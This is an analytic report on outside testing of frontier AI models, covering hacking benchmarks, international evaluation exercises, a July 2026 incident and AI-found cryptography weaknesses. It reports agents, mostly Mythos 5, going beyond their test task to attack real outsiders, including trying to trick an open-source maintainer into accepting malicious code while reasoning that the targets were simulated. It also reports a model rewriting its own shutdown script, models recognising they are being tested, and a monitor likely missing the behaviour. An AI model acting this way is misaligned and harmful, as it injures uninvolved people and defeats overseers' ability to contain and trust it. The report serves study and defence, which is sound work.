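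The comparison also depends on which American models are included. In CAISI's July assessment, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. Both were on general sale, and K3 was only six to nine percentage points behind them.

The testers had switched off the outer safeguards of the American models. That suits a comparison of capability, but it doesn't show what a criminal can use today, because customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3 attempted the attacks without being modified. For someone without special access, K3 may have been the more useful hacking tool even though it was the weaker model.

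Both tests limited how much work a model could do, which may have held some models back. The same number of tokens also costs different amounts on different models. At the prices UK AISI used in July, one full attempt with Opus 4.6 cost as much as about 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore try many more times with a cheap model, although trying again doesn't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

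The Decoder suggested another reason for K3's weak hacking scores. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few good examples of hacking to train on. This could be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Anthropic had offered Fable for less than three weeks in total before K3 came out, even assuming it resumed sales as soon as the American ban ended. A model can also trail the leaders at hacking because hacking is hard.

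### CAISI's record on Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, put remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at the top, in which he said it was "clear that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Readers in other countries have good reason to wonder whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed its government.

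CAISI's later reports are reassuring on this point, because they include findings in favour of Chinese models. In 2025 it found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In July 2026, none of the 31 publicly known attacks of this kind worked on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, although it resisted CAISI's custom attacks less well than the American models did. CAISI had also described DeepSeek's models as more expensive than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

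The May evaluation also shows why it helps to have a tester other than the developer. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI (2026) estimated a gap of about eight months. The two evaluations differed mainly in their choice of tests. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. A developer can train on public questions but not on private ones, though outsiders can't inspect a private test. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it harder to accuse it of picking unflattering ones.

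To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To measure the lag, CAISI looks for the date when American models reached V4 Pro's level, which was about when OpenAI released GPT-5.

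This method assumes that all tasks measure the same underlying ability. CAISI's results for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, show that this is only roughly true. The model scored 15 points below GPT-5 on one hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench (51% versus 66%), and 34 points below it on another, Cybench (40% versus 74%).

### What open weights allow, and what they take away

Open weights also let businesses check the models they use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already use these models widely, that much of this use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

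But anyone can also remove the safeguards, so CAISI's refusal tests on GLM-5.2 set only a lower limit on the danger, as CAISI points out. Bad findings are harder to act on too, because Moonshot can't fix downloaded copies of K3 the way OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent.

Testers therefore benefit when a developer releases a model before its weights. K3 was available for up to 11 days before its weights were due, and UK AISI and CAISI published their findings within that time. If either had found a serious problem, Moonshot would have learned of it in time to withhold the weights, though neither institute could have forced it to.

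DeepSeek has now made this two-stage approach formal policy. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that under rules published on 3 December, the company must approve the online release of a model and the release of its weights separately. About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried to in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. People who download a model get it without those filters, so a test of the online service can miss much of the risk.

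Policies like DeepSeek's could also end testing without permission. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought Chinese regulation might be about to change. If Chinese developers withheld the weights of their best models, British and American testers would have roughly the same access to those models as Chinese institutions now have to American ones. A Chinese institution can download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and test it as thoroughly as CAISI tested GLM-5.2. But to measure the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, it would need Anthropic to switch off the filters, and Anthropic would probably need the American government's approval.

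For now, Chinese developers still publish the weights of very capable models. On 8 December, UK AISI reported that a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on its new cyber ranges. Anyone can download the model, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). The model refused none of the institute's hacking tasks, even though the testers had not modified it or tried to get around its safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42.

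Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so on this measure open-weight models were at most six months behind. The July finding that K3 was far behind the leaders was therefore a poor guide to what attackers could use by the end of the year. Restrictions on who may use Mythos 5 now protect much less than they did in June. Restrictions on its successors and GPT-6.2 Astra are still useful if those models are better at hacking than K3.1 Pro.

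### The International Network

One institute can't test every model in every language, and a small country may not be able to test many models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was set up in November 2024 to develop common methods. China is not one of its ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

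The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. The members all want good measurement but also have their own interests. CAISI (2026) wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

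The members have published three joint exercises. Every member except the United States took part in the most recent, a 2025 exercise on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exercise aimed to improve testing methods rather than rank models, and it identifies the models only by letters.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. Its team ran two models, one closed and one open-weight, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing a malicious instruction. The tools were simulated, so the agent could not affect real people. Two other models and human reviewers then judged each run.

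The closed model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the open-weight model in 14% to 35%. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task, so many of the failures did not involve malice.

Both models resisted the hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Farsi results, thought this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi and often failed to use the translated tools, not because they were behaving more safely. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

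Even the better of the two judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, again depending on the language. Both judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans. The human reviewers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

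### What changed the hacking results

UK AISI led the other half of the exercise. With Australia and the EU AI Office, it ran two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking tasks. The teams started from the same settings and then changed one at a time.

Most of the changes made little difference. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions had no significant effect. Making the answers more random worsened one model's performance but not the other's. The choice of task set had by far the largest effect, because one set was much harder.

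Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens also produced almost no extra successes. One model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder set, but it used the extra tokens only on approaches that didn't work. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was still improving at 100 million tokens in 2026, so a tester who copies the limit from an older study may underestimate new models.

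Faults in the tests had a larger effect than many of the settings. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A country that reused the success rates without reading the records would have mistaken these faults for weakness in the models.

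The results also depend on how successes are counted. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some but not all of its ten attempts. An average over the attempts gives these tasks partial credit and is the better measure of the model's reliability. Counting every task solved at least once gives them full credit and better indicates what a patient attacker could eventually do.

### Taking part without being able to repeat the test

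Members had very different roles. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some tests of their own in the third. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and reviewed the Kiswahili results, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so a lack of money can't fully explain the difference in roles.

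Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have chosen these roles, and that the reports may leave out some of what they did. Still, a country that has only contributed tasks and translations can't necessarily test the next model by itself. This mattered in the Kiswahili tests, where the automated judges were especially unreliable and Kenya, which was well placed to notice, did not control them.

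### What must match for a result to be useful abroad

In February 2026 the network published a list of points its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes the principles that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, that reports should state their uncertainty, and that testers should consider different languages and cultures. Members had not agreed on how much to disclose when the details of a test could help an attacker. Canada's institute later proposed that testers explain their purpose and methods but keep private any sensitive material, such as hacking tasks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

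More detailed guidance followed in July. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that testers keep full records of each run, including the model version, the company that hosted it, the settings, the test code, the scoring rules and whether the safeguards were on. Testers should score every model the same way. They can vary the instructions and settings if the aim is to find out the most each model can do, since wording that suits one model may not suit another.

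The guidance covers automatically marked tests, such as question sets. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. That excludes nearly all the hacking tests governments now rely on, though much of the advice still applies to them. The network plans to work on agents next.

The exercises and CAISI's tests suggest what another country should check before it uses a result.

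| What to compare | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and hosting | A compressed copy or a faulty set-up can make a model look weaker |
| Safeguards | Concordia AI's result for a DeepSeek model was 40% without filters and 12% with them |
| Tools and test environment | One wrong file name caused four of ten attempts to fail |
| Budget | More tokens helped Mythos Preview but not the models in the 2025 exercise |
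| Scoring | An average and a count of tasks solved at least once can differ widely |

These details can matter even within one report. In the 2025 exercise, the Canadian team gave the closed model's pass rate in English as 57%, while the French team gave 60%, presumably for the same runs. The gap may come from differences in how the teams treated tasks that nobody could assess.

Careful testers can reach different answers because they ask different questions. For example, their estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the leading American models differed for this reason.

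| Source of the estimate | What it is based on | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |

To estimate how long defenders have before attackers get a similar tool, a foreign cyber security agency should use UK AISI's figures, because CAISI's also reflect mathematics and science. It is safest to plan for the shorter of the two, five months, because wasting some effort by preparing too early is better than risking that attackers get the tool before the agency's organisations have patched their systems.

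Other countries can repeat only part of the Kimi K3 assessment. ExploitBench is public, so an institute in Germany or Kenya with K3's weights and enough computing power could check K3's 32% result. It would need the developers to switch off their filters to check the 76% result for the leading American models, and it would need UK AISI's help to repeat the attack on The Last Ones.

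## When a test reached real people: the security of outside testing

A developer that switches off its filters for an outside tester relies on that tester to contain the model. In July 2026 UK AISI failed to contain AI agents it was testing, and they took harmful action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. The incident is the strongest practical argument against wider access, because each extra tester could leak something useful to criminals or rivals, or let a dangerous model act on outsiders.

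### The July incident

The agents' task was to attack a simulated network. UK AISI had turned off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

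In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the five other models took none in 44 runs. Some agents built on what another agent had left online, so the runs were not independent and these counts do not give reliable rates.

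None of the July agents broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from other systems. They did not need to, because UK AISI had connected them to the internet. In March the institute had published a test of whether agents can escape, and in April it had reported that an agent inside one of its own sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity.

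UK AISI wrote that it had judged internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also went beyond the task in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The quick response is also less reassuring because the first of these actions dates from 25 July, up to three days before the alert.

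Developers have had similar incidents. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal, describes how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the open internet during tests and broke into real systems. OpenAI's models did so in an internal test, but some of the other cases happened in an environment that Irregular, an outside tester, had built for several developers. The incidents therefore don't show that the developers were equally careless.

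Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff invented a company name for a simulated target without realising that it matched a real internet domain, and left internet access on by mistake. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real domain, and some reached a database there. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, 100 trial runs would have about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while 10,000 real runs would have a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

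Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete such an evaluation. Longer access would make tests more thorough, and also safer if testers used some of the extra time to check their own environments.

### What UK AISI changed

UK AISI told GitHub, the American platform that hosts the open-source project, before going public, and contacted other affected parties. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 6 August, nine days after the alert, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) had described the institute's findings in the trade press.

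UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, reports that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. The NCSC supported the work. The institute could then resume most of its evaluations, though it described the changes as only a first phase.

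The pause stopped the institute's riskiest testing for about two months. During that time, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although UK AISI did study Astra's behaviour in simulations. OpenAI had also slowed its own testing after the Hugging Face incident, and on 7 August it paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

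The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) on 12 November. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give the agent only short-lived credentials, and to practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

### Two investigations of the same evidence

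A developer usually holds the evidence about its model and outsiders ask to see it, but after the July incident UK AISI held the transcripts and Anthropic needed permission to read them. The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group got copies without the sensitive information. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

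An obvious explanation for the behaviour was that Mythos 5 believed the real people it targeted were not real, since it had described them as simulated characters in the exercise. UK AISI's own researchers tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) by recreating the moment just before the attack in a simulation with no internet access. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the agent was on the real internet, then let the model continue.

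With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually described the attack as harmful and out of scope when asked directly. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit order not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The order therefore helped a great deal, and UK AISI had given its agents no such order in July. But 3 failures in 25 could mean a true failure rate of anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and any rate in that range is far too high when the target might be a real person. This supports the Australian warning about relying on instructions. The experiment may somewhat understate how well instructions work, though, because the order was in the model's summary of its work, and a tester would normally put it in the task itself.

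Mistaking the maintainer for a simulation is at best a partial explanation, because Mythos 5 kept attacking when it had ample evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached the conclusion that let it continue the task instead of weighing the evidence. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and none for thinking the maintainer was real. In 83% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools, which plenty of real programmers use. In 12%, it treated the date being 2026 as a sign that the world was fake.

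Less capable Anthropic models made these arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for conclusions that helped them finish the task. They couldn't test this without detailed information about Anthropic's training.

By then, Anthropic had examined several incidents of its own, including one with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found a similar bias towards treating targets as simulated. It also found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour in one incident, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate. In October, Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the conduct in that incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

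UK AISI looks better if the model was at fault and Anthropic looks better if the test was, so their agreement about the bias makes the finding more credible. But the two groups discussed their findings as they worked, so their conclusions aren't fully independent. UK AISI also ran the simulations and classified the answers with Opus 5, an Anthropic model that was among those being tested. METR's review could therefore still be useful.

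UK AISI also tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with their cyber filters off, in 100 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was stuck on a hacking task and could attack an outsider to make progress.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
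| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it predicted the attack would fail. A more capable model that decided on the same basis might have gone ahead with it.

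The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but the reason is unclear. They may be better behaved or better at recognising tests of their behaviour. They were much more likely to consider that they might be in such a test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that this kind of awareness could make safety evaluations unreliable.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated correctly that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently if it believed they were real. But the July agents also said that their targets were simulated, and they were wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

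### Testing with or without the internet

Disconnecting a test from the internet is the simplest way to protect outsiders. Technology firms have isolated dangerous software this way for a generation, according to Claims Journal. But real attackers have internet access, so an offline test can underestimate what a model would do for them. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers need to get as close as possible to the actual threat. A simulated internet is only a partial substitute, because a model like Astra often identifies it as fake.

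Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security firm Quorum Cyber, told Bloomberg that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". That fairly describes the summer's events, but it is a poor reason to keep testing models that way. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne pointed out that there may be victims nobody knows about, which is a reason for more caution.

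Lahav's argument is better, but it matters mainly when a model fails. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 runs without internet access, and giving it access would hardly have changed the conclusion. A tester could therefore test every model offline first, then give only those that fail access to a short list of approved sites. This would still leave out attacks that depend on searching the internet freely, but far fewer tests would put outsiders at risk.

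UK AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of having it by default.

Live monitoring offers limited protection. Irregular explains that ordinary security tools flag most of what a hacking agent does, because the agent is supposed to attack things. The monitor has to distinguish an attack on the simulated company from an attack on a real one. If it relies on the model's own reasoning to do this, it may repeat the model's mistakes. A network rule that blocks every unapproved destination doesn't depend on that reasoning, so it is the safer first line of defence. Monitoring can then catch misuse of the approved sites.

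### RUSI's framework for secure access

Outside access can also lead to leaks. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model. The full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not take them back. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began. A developer can at least cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers. Employees are a risk too. In 2025, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

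*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) mapped such risks for RUSI in May, two months before the UK AISI incident. It drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers and evaluators. Google supported the project.

The paper describes seven risks. Someone could steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, or get around its safeguards. A tester could expose sensitive material by accident, lose control of a login, or keep access after it should have ended. The paper treats use of the model for real-world harm as a possible outcome of these risks. It rates each risk as low, medium or high for eight types of access, and describes the ratings as indicative.

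| What the tester can do | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Send queries and read answers | Getting around the safeguards |
| Read the model's internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Change the model's internals | Tampering, getting around the safeguards, real-world harm, access that lasts too long |
| See or change system settings | None |
| See training data | Rebuilding the model, accidental exposure |
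| See test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Use tools and connected systems | Access that lasts too long |
| Use the computing infrastructure | Stolen logins, access that lasts too long |

This makes it possible to match protections to what a tester will do, rather than treat all outside access as equally dangerous. A tester who only sends queries needs much lighter controls than one who can retrain the model. Hurel and colleagues use the same three graded access levels as the January 2026 proposal for access standards, so a contract could combine the two schemes.

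But the framework largely doesn't cover the kind of incident that happened in July. UK AISI's agents caused trouble through tools and an internet connection. Hurel and colleagues list only two risks for that type of access, and neither is harm to outsiders. They focus mainly on people who misuse access or make mistakes, and say they set aside misbehaviour that comes from the model itself. A tester could have followed every recommendation about logins and contracts and still had the same incident.

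Many of the proposed protections are already common, such as temporary accounts, session logs and keeping the weights where testers cannot copy them. Developers would also give each tester only the access the test requires and require multi-factor authentication. Developers and evaluators would screen staff together and agree on rules for storing transcripts. Their contracts would require evaluators to pass a security assessment before getting access, report breaches, and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

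Hurel and colleagues assign 8 of their 21 sets of measures to the developer, 13 to the developer and evaluator together, and none to the evaluator alone. They rate tampering as a high risk when testers can change the model, but give no separate set of measures against it. After July, the evaluator needs duties of its own, such as controlling the internet connection, watching the agents and checking that the task can be solved. UK AISI's October changes and the Australian guidance cover much of this.

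RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. The July incident doesn't refute this, because it also produced important evidence about Mythos 5, and excluding outsiders would not have prevented OpenAI's internal incident. But the recommendation doesn't specify how secure a tester must be before it gets access. The security assessment could settle that, but if each developer sets its own, it could use the assessment to turn away testers it dislikes. Strict requirements could also exclude universities and the institutes of small countries. A common standard, with an independent body to check it, would deal with the first problem, and shared facilities might help with the second.

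The framework also suggests liability waivers for good-faith research. A waiver can settle claims between a developer and an evaluator, but it cannot bind the maintainer of an open-source project, who never agreed to take part and may live in a third country.

### Deep access without handing over the model

Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves for testers who need access to weights. The August 2026 pilot with Google and AVERI showed that an enclave can protect both the weights and the test questions, though only with a small model and fixed tests.

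An enclave would not have prevented the July incident, because it controls who can see the data, not what an agent does over an internet connection. It could make such an incident harder to notice, because if the developer can't see the test, only the tester is watching the agents. The same applies when the European Commission uses its power to make a developer turn off logging during an evaluation. Hiding the test from the developer also conflicts with the joint review of session logs that Hurel and colleagues recommend. One compromise would be to keep encrypted logs that the developer can open only after an incident, and to put network controls outside the enclave that neither side can switch off alone.

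Testers can instead work on the developer's premises, using its computers under its supervision. The weights and internal documents then stay where they are, and the developer remains responsible for containing the model. Short versions of this arrangement have worked in METR's exercise at Anthropic and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. UK AISI also has a team that attacks developers' internal monitors to find their weak points.

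On-site work also lets outsiders look at a model before it is finished. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

The drawback is that the developer can watch the tester work and decide which rooms, systems and staff are available. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. It compares these examiners to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. An examiner with legal authority would be in a much stronger position than a tester invited by the developer.

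Working on-site or in an enclave would not help a foreign tester against an order like the June directive, which covered use of the models regardless of where the weights or the tester were.

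## Outside review of weaknesses that AI found in cryptography

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without using the model that found it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that AI had found about lattice cryptography, along with their proofs, and cryptographers in several countries could judge them. Two days later, the American government announced that AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people already use. It did not name the algorithms or publish any proof, so almost nobody could check the claim.

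### What a weakness in cryptography means

*Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that the padlock in a browser means the user's device has set up a secure connection, which relies on very hard mathematical puzzles. Anyone who intercepts the data sees gibberish. Cryptography also provides digital signatures, which let a phone confirm that an update came from its maker. Most of these connections and signatures use one of two methods, RSA or elliptic curves.

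A weakness is a shortcut for solving the puzzle. Cryptographers may call an algorithm "broken" when a shortcut takes less work than the intended level of security requires, even if the shortcut still needs too much computation for anyone to use. Suppose an attacker's computer performs 10^18 steps per second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer.

| Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
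| 2^100 | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | 2 weeks |

An attack that cuts the work of breaking an algorithm from 2^128 steps to 2^100 would be a major scientific result but no use to a thief, while a cut to 2^80 would be an emergency. A bank that hears only that an algorithm is "broken" can't tell which has happened.

Fixing a weakness in cryptography also leaves more past data exposed than patching software does, because a new algorithm can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning of 2 December that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later.

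Until recently the main worry was quantum computers, because a large enough one could solve the math problems behind RSA and elliptic curves. NIST has therefore published standards for "post-quantum" cryptography. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. These problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, are very hard to solve.

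### The lattice papers

Anthropic published four papers. One describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the cryptography more efficient. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices of this type. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice cryptography. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) reviewed the results. Its 21 members include researchers at universities and institutes in the United States, Singapore, Switzerland, France and Germany, and they serve in a personal capacity. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group had launched only the day before, amid online rumours about AI breaking encryption. But several members had had the results since 16 November, which gave them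 two weeks to study them. The group isn't entirely disinterested, since one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Few people without such ties would be qualified to do the review.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack is no practical threat to either standard. It needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even against the smallest versions, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

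The attack matters because of how its cost grows. Let n be the size of each structured piece of the lattice. With a fixed number of pieces, the running time is

n^O(log n)

Leaving out the constants and taking logarithms in base 2, this cost is 2^64 for n = 256 and 2^81 for n = 512. If the cost instead grew like 2^n, doubling n would raise it from 2^256 to 2^512. Larger pieces therefore add much less protection against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed. The real attack is so expensive because of the omitted constants. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding pieces, so the finding does not apply directly to the way they scale.

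Aaronson (2026) wrote more starkly in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography are not really post-quantum at all, though he agreed that the attack is impractical. The difference is mostly about whether "post-quantum" should mean secure against quantum computers in theory or in practice. A hospital choosing software needs to know whether it is secure in practice. NIST needs to know both, because its standards have to last for decades.

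CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether it will ever make the standards cheaper to break. It still advised organisations to keep moving to them, since a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less effort than the new attack takes. Its other advice was to:

- choose the highest security level that each application can support;
- combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both;
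- build systems in which one scheme can be replaced quickly.

It also urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones.

Britain's NCSC similarly said that the research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography and that organisations should keep to its existing timelines, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

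### What a published proof cannot settle

Some attacks are easier to check than others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a faster attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer and CIRG member, compared the two in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack can't be tested that way. A proof checked in Lean helps, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what readers think it means.

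The lattice attack is even further from being practical to run. Lean can confirm the proof, but CIRG separately estimated the computing resources the attack would need against ML-KEM, with help from AI models.

Anthropic also said it had found no better attack by an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Reviewers can't use a proof to confirm that a search was thorough. CIRG counted the lack of success as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. As with a failed hacking test, the weight of that evidence depends on what the model tried and how much computing power it had. CIRG asked AI developers to share this information, including which systems resisted attack. Outsiders would need to use the model themselves to verify such a report fully.

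### The weaknesses that nobody published

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of America's most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster migration the same day.

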